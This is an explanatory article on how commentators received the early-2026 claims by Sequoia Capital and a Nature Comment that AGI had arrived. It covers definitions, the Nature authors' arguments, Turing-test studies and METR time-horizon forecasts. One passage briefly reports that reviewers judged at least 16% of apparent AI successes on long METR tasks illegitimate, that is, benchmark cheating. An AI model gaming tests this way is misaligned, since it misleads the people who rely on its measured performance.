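# How commentators received the early 2026 declarations that AGI had arrived, from Nature to Sequoia Capital

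## The two declarations and the state of AI when they appeared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with broad competence comparable to a human's. For decades researchers predicted it or worked towards it. In the first weeks of 2026 two groups, writing separately, declared that it had arrived. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made the claim on 14 January in *2026: This is AGI*, an essay for company founders. Four academics made the same claim in the scientific journal *Nature* at the start of February, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

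Sequoia's declaration came out in January, almost three weeks before the *Nature* article and before the two AI models that made news in the first week of February. Commentators nonetheless often date both declarations to February.

### The terms

Both declarations concern large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human supervision. Today's agents are usually LLMs with extra software around them. Grady and Huang wrote mainly about long-horizon agents, which work on a task for a long time and correct their own mistakes. Researchers compare LLMs and agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

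Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is much stronger than AGI. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* explains that a machine with the intelligence of an average person could count as AGI without being superintelligent.

AGI has no settled definition. Goldman's *Fortune* article *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025) traces one of the earliest uses of the term to a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could do industrial or military work. In the early 2000s the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised the term for a system that could learn to reliably do any cognitive task that a competent human can. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically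 valuable work. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, required only that a system be at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI more strictly, as a "hypothetical" AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It came out on 3 February (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on the law blog Inside Privacy), the same week that four academics told *Nature*'s readers AGI existed.

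Part of that gap comes from wording. A system that passes law exams but cannot reliably count the objects in a photograph might meet a standard of "most tasks" and fail one of "almost all".

### Earlier claims that AGI had arrived

The claim predated 2026. In March 2023 Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. "Sparks" showed that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, according to Krakauer's summary in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The word "sparks" was a hedge, as the researchers reported early signs of general intelligence but did not announce that it had arrived.

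That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the claim without hedging in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the property that matters, generality. The models could handle almost any topic and many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, converse in dozens of languages, and pick up a new task from a description in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig granted that the models invented citations and got simple arithmetic wrong, but compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though every later computer outclasses it. They wrote that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project".

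They also argued that so few people agreed with them because of doubts about how to measure AGI, loyalty to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes thought the essay had merit, but he considered only the doubts about measurement a good objection and the other three straw men.

Within about a week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a harsher reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). He placed the essay in a long line of premature announcements, going back to the belief, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that computer vision could be solved in a single summer. He also gave a recent example from late September 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced, perhaps as a joke, that his company had achieved AGI internally, then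 took it back a few hours later.

### The cooler mood of 2025

By the summer of 2025, the people who had talked most about AGI were backing away from the word. Altman wrote that January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but a few months later he was calling it "not a super-useful term", Goldman reported on 25 August. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, predicted in an April talk that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, both called AGI overhyped.

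Goldman attributed much of the change to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released early that month. Many people had expected a breakthrough but saw an incremental improvement. Goertzel, who had helped popularise the term AGI, thought the model was impressive but nowhere near AGI, since it lacked real understanding and could not keep learning. Some market analysts welcomed the new restraint as healthy. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, suspected that companies were showing restraint because a company that declines to say what it is building is harder to regulate.

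The term "AGI" also mattered financially. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, a declaration by OpenAI's nonprofit board that the company had achieved AGI would restrict Microsoft's access to later technology. Microsoft was reportedly pressing to have the clause removed. Executives therefore had reasons to use or avoid the term that had little to do with what the models could do. This was part of the background to the surprise at the declarations five months later, neither of which came from a company that builds the leading models.

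### Sequoia's essay

Grady runs Sequoia with Alfred Lin, and Huang is a partner there. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* describes a firm courting AI companies hard. Grady, Huang and a former head of Sequoia all worked to get the firm into one late funding round at the chip start-up Etched. A venture capital firm makes money when the start-ups it backs grow, so Sequoia gains if able founders start AI companies and come to it for funding.

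"We are investors," Grady and Huang wrote, and they disclaimed the authority to propose a technical definition of AGI. They offered a functional one instead, the ability to figure things out, and spent much of the essay on practical questions for founders about which work an agent can now do, how to make it reliable, and how to price it. They thanked several people for reading drafts, including Noam Brown of OpenAI and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. They also listed products that they said already worked like an employee, including those of the legal AI company Harvey and the chip design company Ricursive. Sequoia Capital promoted podcast episodes about both companies alongside the essay on its website.

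Two days after publication, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang took the argument to a technology talk show. According to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026), they issued a "call to arms for founders" and warned against sitting back and expecting AGI to solve problems by itself. By 25 January an investment blogger had excerpted the essay, with its date, in *Sequoia Capital: "2026: This is AGI"* (2026). The essay is best read as informed advocacy by people with a stake in whether AGI has arrived, though that does not make its claim false.

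### The Comment in *Nature*

The article by Chen and colleagues went online on about 2 February and appeared in print in the 5 February issue (volume 650, pages 36 to 40). The philosophy news site Daily Nous announced it the day it went online, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and the philosophy blog Leiter Reports followed on 3 February with *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026).

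Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science. Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen on linguistics and computer science, and David Danks on data science, philosophy and policy. According to the university's account, written by Johnson, they had discussed the question for about a year. That account presents all four as San Diego faculty, but Daily Nous placed Danks at the University of Virginia. One of the four also had a job at Goodfire AI, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, so the academics had a tie to the industry too, though their text, unlike Sequoia's, was not a pitch to founders. They argued that by reasonable standards current LLMs already have general intelligence.

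Chen and colleagues wrote a Comment, which many readers did not realize is a signed opinion article. *Nature* invited it, Johnson reports. By contrast, scientists submit research papers with their methods and data, and outside experts review them before the editors accept them. The publisher's help page *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?* invites researchers to send in research articles and reviews, but cautions that many other sections of *Nature* take no unsolicited pieces. Chen and colleagues interpreted results that other people had already published and reported no new experiment. PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, files the article under "News" and has no abstract for it.

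A Comment also differs from an editorial, in which the journal's staff set out the journal's own position and which they leave unsigned for that reason. Grant, in *Editorials* in *The Scientist*, named *Nature* and *The Lancet* as two of the few major journals that had kept up the practice. By printing the Comment, *Nature*'s editors judged its argument worth their readers' time, but they did not adopt its conclusion. Some readers thought they had. One, in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, found it extraordinary that such an old journal was "essentially saying" that AI had reached human-level intelligence.

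### What AI could do in early 2026

Both declarations were written with models from late 2025 in mind. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, described the abilities of such systems as "jagged", meaning expert at some tasks but poor at others that people find easy. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and leading models got over 80% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Yet a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent mid-task, and in one study models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Bengio and colleagues also reported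 that most experts thought AI could not yet carry out a project of several days on its own.

For agents, the most cited figure was the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The LessWrong forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reported METR's estimate, which had a very wide margin of error, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

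Drawing on METR's work, Grady and Huang put reliable agent work at about 30 minutes, close to the half-hour in Bengio and colleagues' report, and assumed that the figure doubled every seven months. Going from half an hour to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, so they predicted that agents would do a full day's work by 2028. Two weeks later METR revised its method. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), dated 29 January, reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Four doublings at that pace take just under a year. The faster rate applies to tasks that models complete half the time, which is a laxer standard than reliable work, but the investors' assumed growth rate was still cautious.

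On 5 February, the day of the print issue, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* introduced a model that could sustain long tasks better than its predecessor, along with a feature that lets several agents work in parallel as a team. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented a coding model that could also operate a computer. It scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, against 38.2% for the previous Codex model and about 72% for people. Both companies claimed the lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark.

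OpenAI also described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", because staff had used early versions to debug its training and manage its deployment. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that Codex had built itself. The technology site Ars Technica called that an overstatement in *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026), since other software firms were already using AI for similar tasks.

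Neither declaration could have rested on these two models, but many people read the *Nature* Comment in the week the models came out. Claude Opus 4.6 was a large step at the time. By 21 February METR had put its time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes for an 80% success rate. But the models soon looked ordinary. In the model database of Epoch AI, a research group, Opus 4.6 ranked second of the 155 models tracked at its release and has since ranked 37th of 240.

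## The case made by the Nature authors and the case made by Sequoia

Chen and colleagues made a philosophical argument about what general intelligence is and how to recognise it, then applied that argument to LLMs. Grady and Huang described the work that AI agents had recently begun to do. Both groups declared that AGI had arrived, but they meant different things by the term, so evidence against one case may not weaken the other.

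### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues begin by assuming that humans have general intelligence. Some people think that nothing has it, humans included. In a passage that a reader quoted on Daily Nous, the four academics grant that this view is coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. The assumption matters because they go on to argue that if certain abilities are enough to make a person generally intelligent, the same abilities should be enough in a machine.

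Chen and colleagues use a common informal definition of AGI, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The International AI Safety Report used nearly the same words that week and still called AGI hypothetical, so the definition alone cannot explain the disagreement. Much depends on which human a machine has to match. Chen and colleagues compare it with an individual, and no individual can do everything that people can do collectively. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen says in Johnson's account.

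In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and enough depth. Breadth is ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance within those domains. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so it has depth without breadth, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. Daily Nous quotes the four as saying that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", much as people use the word "bald" without agreeing on a number of hairs. They rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and the calculator, which does not.

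They also strike out four requirements that they think people wrongly add:

- **Perfection.** Few humans have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism.
- **Universality.** No person can do every cognitive task. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and a human cannot, which does not count against human intelligence.
- **Human-like design.** The human brain is only one way to build a thinking system.
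- **Superintelligence.** A system can match people without surpassing them. Chen thinks much of the public debate confuses the two standards, a complaint that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already made in 2023.

People judge one another's understanding by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads. Chen and colleagues want to judge whether a machine qualifies as AGI in the same way. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence builds up. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the available evidence. If a new colleague handles one unfamiliar problem after another, the best explanation is that she is intelligent. By the same reasoning, Chen and colleagues conclude that "we are observing AGI of a high degree".

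This inference is weaker if another explanation fits the evidence equally well. The main rival explanation for LLMs is that they recombine memorised text, and the academics answer it separately. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised another objection on Daily Nous, that the inference should also take into account what we know about how engineers built the machine. Bergen, one of the four, concedes that the builders' knowledge is limited, and told the university that researchers had made very capable systems without understanding why they had succeeded.

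The argument also depends on a form of functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and how its states work together, whatever it is made of. Chen and colleagues call intelligence "a functional property". *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought*, in Tech Policy Press, rejects that view. Readers who also reject it will not accept the conclusion, however well the models perform.

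### Three tiers of evidence

In Johnson's summary, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers of increasing difficulty. At the lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, a system must have basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

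The Nature authors claim that leading LLMs have reached the Turing-test and expert levels. In February they did not claim that the models had reached the superhuman level, and they did not need to, since hardly any human reaches it and we still consider people generally intelligent. They think the models have already done more than we ask of people, whom we credit with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence", usually a few minutes of sensible conversation with a stranger.

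For the expert level, Chen and colleagues cite gold-medal olympiad results, theorems that models helped leading mathematicians to prove, and scientific hypotheses that later held up in experiments. These are good evidence of depth but weaker evidence of breadth, because they record what the models do best, and the abilities of early 2026 systems were uneven. The generation of systems that won olympiad medals also included an agent that a pop-up advertisement could derail and a model that knew little about Ethiopian culture. Chen and colleagues can answer that AGI never required universality and that people have gaps too. But because they declined to set a threshold, they cannot say how many gaps would be too many, and anyone who weighs the gaps more heavily can accept all of their evidence and still reject the conclusion.

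### The GPT-4.5 Turing test

For the lowest tier, they had evidence from their own campus. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", now called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had passed it. The second author is the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment.

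Jones and Bergen ran two randomised tests on separate groups of people and registered their plans in advance. Each participant held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI system, then decided which partner was the human. Random guessing would identify the AI as the human half the time. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly more or less often than they picked the real people.

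The lowest scores were 21% for GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and 23% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, so this test must be measuring something other than general ability. The same researchers had found signs of this a year earlier in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). Each participant talked to a single partner, and participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. After studying the participants' strategies, Jones and Bergen suggested that stylistic, social and emotional cues mattered more than intelligence as traditionally understood.

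The 73% figure therefore shows that a well-instructed model can pass as a person for five minutes, but by itself it shows little about general intelligence. Chen and colleagues use it to support only their lowest tier. Some readers thought their argument relied more heavily on the Turing test. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) interpreted Chen and colleagues as reaffirming the test as the only viable way to evaluate general intelligence, although they wrote that "no single test is definitive".

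### Ten objections and the replies

Mindplex counts ten objections that the Comment tries to answer. They are that LLMs

1. are just parrots,
2. lack a model of the world,
3. understand only words,
4. have no body,
5. lack agency,
6. lack a sense of self,
7. learn inefficiently,
8. hallucinate, which means that they present false information as true,
9. fail to meet economic demands, and
10. have an intelligence too alien to count.

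The parrot objection is that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data and understand nothing. If so, they should fail on new kinds of problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved new, unpublished mathematical problems, and that the objection therefore looks weaker as the evidence grows. This is their most important reply because it removes the main rival explanation for the models' performance. It is also the easiest to test, since anyone can write a new problem and see whether a model solves it. Defenders of the parrot view can always say that a new problem was similar enough to old ones, but that defence gets harder to sustain as the problems become more unusual.

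**World models.** Critics say that an LLM has no inner representation of its physical surroundings and so cannot really understand them. The four use a less demanding standard, under which a system has a world model if it can work out how things would go under different conditions. A system meets this standard if it can say what happens to a glass of water when somebody tilts the table it is on, however it reached the answer. The philosopher Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that this assumes right answers can amount to understanding, which opponents such as John Searle deny.

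Chen and colleagues write that patterns in human language encode "much of the structure of reality itself", which would weaken the complaint that a system trained on language knows only words. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent, though critics soon pointed out that he did have a body.

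The academics concede that present-day LLMs "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to give them a task. But they deny that intelligence requires such agency. They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when consulted. They say autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and Danks, the member of the group who works on policy, sees growing autonomy as a reason to attend urgently to design and governance. Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader, said he would have asked a student for significantly more argument than this.

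**Learning efficiency.** A child can learn a concept from a few examples, while an LLM needs enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out billions of years of evolutionary "pre-training", which gave the child's brain useful assumptions about the world before any learning began. They also argue that how quickly someone acquires an ability does not affect how good it is. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

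**Hallucination.** They say that models now hallucinate less, and that people also have false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions, which they often report with confidence. Nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Another reader pointed out that a professor can usually say where her knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are harder to anticipate.

**Economic demands and alien intelligence.** According to Johnson's summary, industry leaders ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, standards based on what would make money. The academics say that speed, efficiency and profit may result from intelligence but are not part of its definition. They accept that the models' intelligence is alien, but say this is no reason to deny that it exists.

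Most of these replies cite a real or imagined person or creature that lacks the feature in question but that we would still call intelligent. This is a fair way to show that intelligence does not require a body, fast learning or a flawless memory. It is less effective against a critic who objects that LLMs lack several features at once. Hawking could barely move, but he had goals, a sense of self and years of physical experience from before his illness, and a current LLM lacks all three.

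The four also suspect that some resistance is emotional. They borrow Turing's phrase "heads in the sand" for people who deny that machines can think because the consequences would be dreadful, and they compare the present to the upheavals that followed Copernicus and Darwin. Emotional resistance may explain why some people disagree with them, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

### Sequoia's definition and its example

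Grady and Huang were interested in what AGI is for, not in settling the philosophy. Their essay on Sequoia Capital's website opens with an anecdote about asking leading researchers to define AGI. The researchers looked at one another and replied that each had their own definition but would know AGI when they saw it. Grady and Huang quote the favourite question of Sequoia's founder, Don Valentine, "so what?", and define AGI as "the ability to figure things out".

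They say that a person who can figure things out has some knowledge, can reason about it, and can keep trying until the answer comes. They match each of these to a technical development:

| Human ability | AI counterpart | When it arrived, according to Grady and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline knowledge | Pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text | 2022, with ChatGPT |
| Reasoning | Inference-time compute, the computing power a model spends working on a problem before it answers | Late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 |
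| Iteration | Long-horizon agents, which act, check the result and try again | "The last few weeks", with Claude Code and other coding agents |

Grady and Huang argue that iteration turned capable models into AGI, and they credit it to two techniques. One is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model during training for staying on course through a long task. The other is the agent harness, the software around a model that makes up for its known weaknesses, for instance by passing notes from one stage of a task to the next when the model's working memory fills up. The big laboratories do most of the reinforcement learning, but a start-up can build a harness, so the theory leaves a role for the founders whom Sequoia wants to fund.

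They illustrate this with the story of a founder who asks an agent to find a head of developer relations, someone senior engineers would respect and who enjoys being on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn for people with the right job titles and gets hundreds of profiles, but it can learn little from them about who is good at the work. So it looks for conference talks on YouTube, finds more than 50 speakers and keeps those whose talks got a strong response. It then checks their Twitter accounts and finds that half are inactive or only repeat company news, but about a dozen have a real following. The agent narrows these to three people who have been posting less in the past three months, on the theory that they may be losing interest in their jobs. One has just changed jobs, another runs a company with new funding, and the third works at a company that has recently laid off marketing staff.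 The agent drafts the third a friendly email, completing the whole search in 31 minutes.

The example illustrates figuring things out well, because the agent abandons a method that is not working and nobody tells it what to try next. But it is thin evidence, because Grady and Huang name neither the founder nor the agent, and the story stops before the candidate has replied. She may also have been posting less only because she was busy or on holiday. Grady and Huang admit that agents still "hallucinate, lose context, and sometimes charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", but maintain that these failures are increasingly fixable.

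They offer another test, which they credit to the investor Sarah Guo: whether you can hire an agent. They are inconsistent about when this becomes possible. They write, "Soon you'll be able to hire an agent," but then say that you can "hire" GPT-5.2, Claude, Grok or Gemini today, putting the verb in quotation marks. They then list products that each "functions as" a professional, such as Juicebox as a recruiter, XBOW as a tester who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses, and Harmonic's Aristotle as a mathematician. They give no failure rates for these products. On a talk show two days later, they said AI was changing from a productivity tool to an autonomous workforce, according to TBPN Digest. They also predicted that agents would increasingly choose software for themselves, so vendors could no longer rely on people being used to their interface.

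### Checking the extrapolation

Grady and Huang start from 30 minutes of reliable work by agents and assume that this doubles every seven months. By 2028, they expect agents to reliably complete tasks that take a human expert a full day. They expect this to rise to a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

If the horizon is 30 minutes in January 2026 and doubles every seven months, after *t* months it is 30 minutes × 2^(*t*/7). It reaches an eight-hour day after four doublings, or 28 months, in May 2028. The table repeats the calculation for longer tasks, assuming a working year of 250 eight-hour days. Its last column uses a more recent estimate of the doubling time, 129 days.

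| Length of task | Working hours | Doublings from 30 minutes | Date at 7 months per doubling | Sequoia's date | Date at 129 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 8 | 4 | May 2028 | 2028 | June 2027 |
| A year | 2,000 | 12 | January 2033 | 2034 | April 2030 |
| A century | 200,000 | 18.6 | November 2036 | 2037 | August 2032 |

The date for a day's work is right. The other two are about a year later than the stated assumptions imply, which could come from rounding or a slightly longer doubling time. Halving the starting point to 15 minutes would delay every date by only seven months. Changing the doubling time has a much larger effect, as the last column shows.

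The forecasts also depend on the trend lasting. METR's measurements cover models from 2019 onwards, and its overall rate implies about 12 doublings in that time. Reaching a century would take more than 18 further doublings, so the trend would have to continue for longer than it has been observed. This makes the forecast for 2037 much more speculative than the one for 2028, which extends the data only modestly.

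### What METR measures

The hours in METR's time horizon are human working hours, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in a few minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program by moving work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR gives each model many such tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

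Grady and Huang blur this distinction. The 31 minutes in the recruiting story is how long the agent took, and a human recruiter would probably have needed much longer. METR's figures also come mostly from software tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. The same trend might not hold for recruiting, where a wrong choice may take months to show.

Sequoia's forecast also depends on what "reliably" means. METR's headline figure is the length of task at which a model fails half the time, and no employer would call that reliable. The investors partly allowed for this by starting from half an hour rather than METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost five hours. If 50% were enough, agents reached a full day's work only three weeks after the essay, with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. At an 80% chance of success, METR first put that model at 1 hour 3 minutes, roughly three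 doublings short of a day. Even at seven months per doubling, agents would close that gap by the autumn of 2027, so Sequoia's date of 2028 holds up if "reliably" means four times out of five, though an employer might well expect better.

On 3 March METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12.0, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. As of October 2026, Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. METR's January revision had put it at 130.8 days for the same period and 196.5 days for the whole record. A doubling time of seven months is therefore close to the long-run rate, but progress has been faster since 2023.

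*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the LessWrong forum, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so quickly. The 80% horizon has been growing at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are still shorter, by about the same ratio, than those they complete half the time.

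The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models already succeed at almost all of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says results on the longest tasks are shaky because there are few such tasks and their human completion times are more often guessed than measured. The author had forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026 and was surprised to see an estimate of 12 hours so early in the year, but did not take the number literally. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that when reviewers looked at tasks longer than eight hours, they judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

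As of October, three later models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, had no published time horizon, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave no figure for 80% success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of results, says that METR may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. Sequoia based its forecast on time horizons, which are now least informative about the models that would best test that forecast.

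### How Sequoia restated its claim

In December 2025, a month before the declaration, another essay on Sequoia's website, *AI in 2026* (2025), predicted that the coming year would bring delays in the AGI timeline and in building data centres. The two essays can both be right if the delay applies to a more demanding kind of AGI than agents that can figure things out. But to reconcile them, founders who read both would have had to notice that the meaning of the term had changed.

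On 20 April, Sequoia's partners repeated their January view at an event the firm hosted in San Francisco for more than 150 founders and researchers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The keynote was titled "This is AGI", though *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), Sequoia's own summary of the event, does not use the term AGI. It reports that Grady compared AI to the arrival of cars, rather than to faster horses, and said the cars were here. Huang declared 2026 the year of agents. According to thehuman2ai's *Sequoia AI Ascent 2026* (2026), Grady, Huang and their colleague Konstantine Buhler presented AGI as a practical threshold that AI had crossed, and again defined it as figuring things out, now over hours or days of work.

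By April, Sequoia had tied its claim about AGI still more closely to business advice. In January the three ingredients had been pre-training, inference-time compute and iteration, but in April Huang listed models, tools and harnesses, which are the parts of a product that a start-up might assemble. Grady likewise urged founders to exploit the gap between what the models could do and what large companies had so far put to use.

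The date also became more precise. In January, Grady and Huang had said only that agents crossed the threshold in "the last few weeks". In a briefing that September, Grady dated AGI to November 2025, the month in which Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who spoke at the April event, put the turning point for agents in December 2025, in a write-up that MarketNews' *Sequoia Ascent 2026* (2026) reposted. Karpathy was describing a change in how useful agents were and did not call it AGI. Still, the closeness of the dates suggests that people who worked with these tools noticed a real change at the end of 2025.

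### Where the two cases differ

The sharpest disagreement is over autonomy. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence does not require it, and would count a system that only responds to questions. Grady and Huang make sustained independent work the test. They dismiss the AI applications of 2023 and 2024 as "talkers", some of them very sophisticated, and favor "doers". Chen and colleagues would therefore accept as AGI an LLM that could answer expert questions in every field but could not carry out a task, while Grady and Huang would call it a talker. An agent that could run a recruitment search all day but was very poor at science and mathematics might satisfy Grady and Huang, but it would lack the breadth that Chen and colleagues require.

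The two pieces disagree less about the facts than about what "autonomy" means. Chen and colleagues say that LLMs lack it, meaning mainly that the systems do not set goals or start work unprompted. The autonomy that Grady and Huang celebrate is an agent's ability to keep pursuing a given goal without help. The recruiting agent in their story does nothing until the founder sends it a message, and Chen and colleagues describe coding agents the same way.

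They also disagree about usefulness. Grady and Huang think a new capability matters because of its effect in the real world, and the best evidence they could offer is a product that does a job well enough for someone to pay for it. Chen and colleagues regard commercial standards as a distraction that has led people to ask too much of the machines. METR's measurements therefore matter a good deal to Sequoia's case but very little to the one in *Nature*, since a system can be intelligent without being able to finish a long job.

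Evidence about how the models work, by contrast, could weaken Chen and colleagues' case but not Grady and Huang's. If researchers showed that LLMs solve olympiad problems by matching them to memorised solutions, Chen and colleagues would lose their best argument, because the behaviour would then have a rival explanation. Grady and Huang's case would be unaffected, since they had already written of their agents that "how it happens is of less concern than the fact that it happens".

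## How the declarations were reported in different countries

The two declarations reached mostly separate audiences. Technology newsletters and a business talk show covered Sequoia's essay in mid-January, and a London columnist argued against it. The Nature Comment spread in February through philosophy blogs, AI news sites and the academics' university, and it drew coverage in German and Chinese. Large news organisations appear to have given little attention to either.

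### Sequoia's essay in January

The day after Grady and Huang published, JLW Newsletter's *The Arrival* (2026) opened with an item headed "Sequoia Declares Victory". The next item reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The newsletter therefore presented Sequoia's claim as one of several conflicting opinions about timing. It also attributed the sentence "Functionally, AGI is present" to Sequoia, but that sentence is not in the essay. Grady and Huang made the narrower claim that long-horizon agents "are functionally AGI".

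The Prompt Factory's *"You Are Not Hireable" and Other Bold Claims* ran the headline "Sequoia Says AGI Arrived on January 14th". January 14th was the date of the essay, in which Grady and Huang placed the change in the preceding weeks. Below the headline, the newsletter said Sequoia had declared 2026 the year in which AGI arrives, which makes the declaration sound like a forecast.

The partners were more careful on the talk show TBPN, where they took a much more modest position than "Sequoia Declares Victory" suggests. According to TBPN Digest, Huang said that Sequoia was not predicting superintelligence or an AI that rapidly improves itself. She argued that existing systems were already good enough to build transformative companies, even if all research stopped. When the conversation turned to the economist Tyler Cowen's doubts about how much AI could do for sectors such as healthcare, she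 conceded that AI had made less progress in physical work than in digital work.

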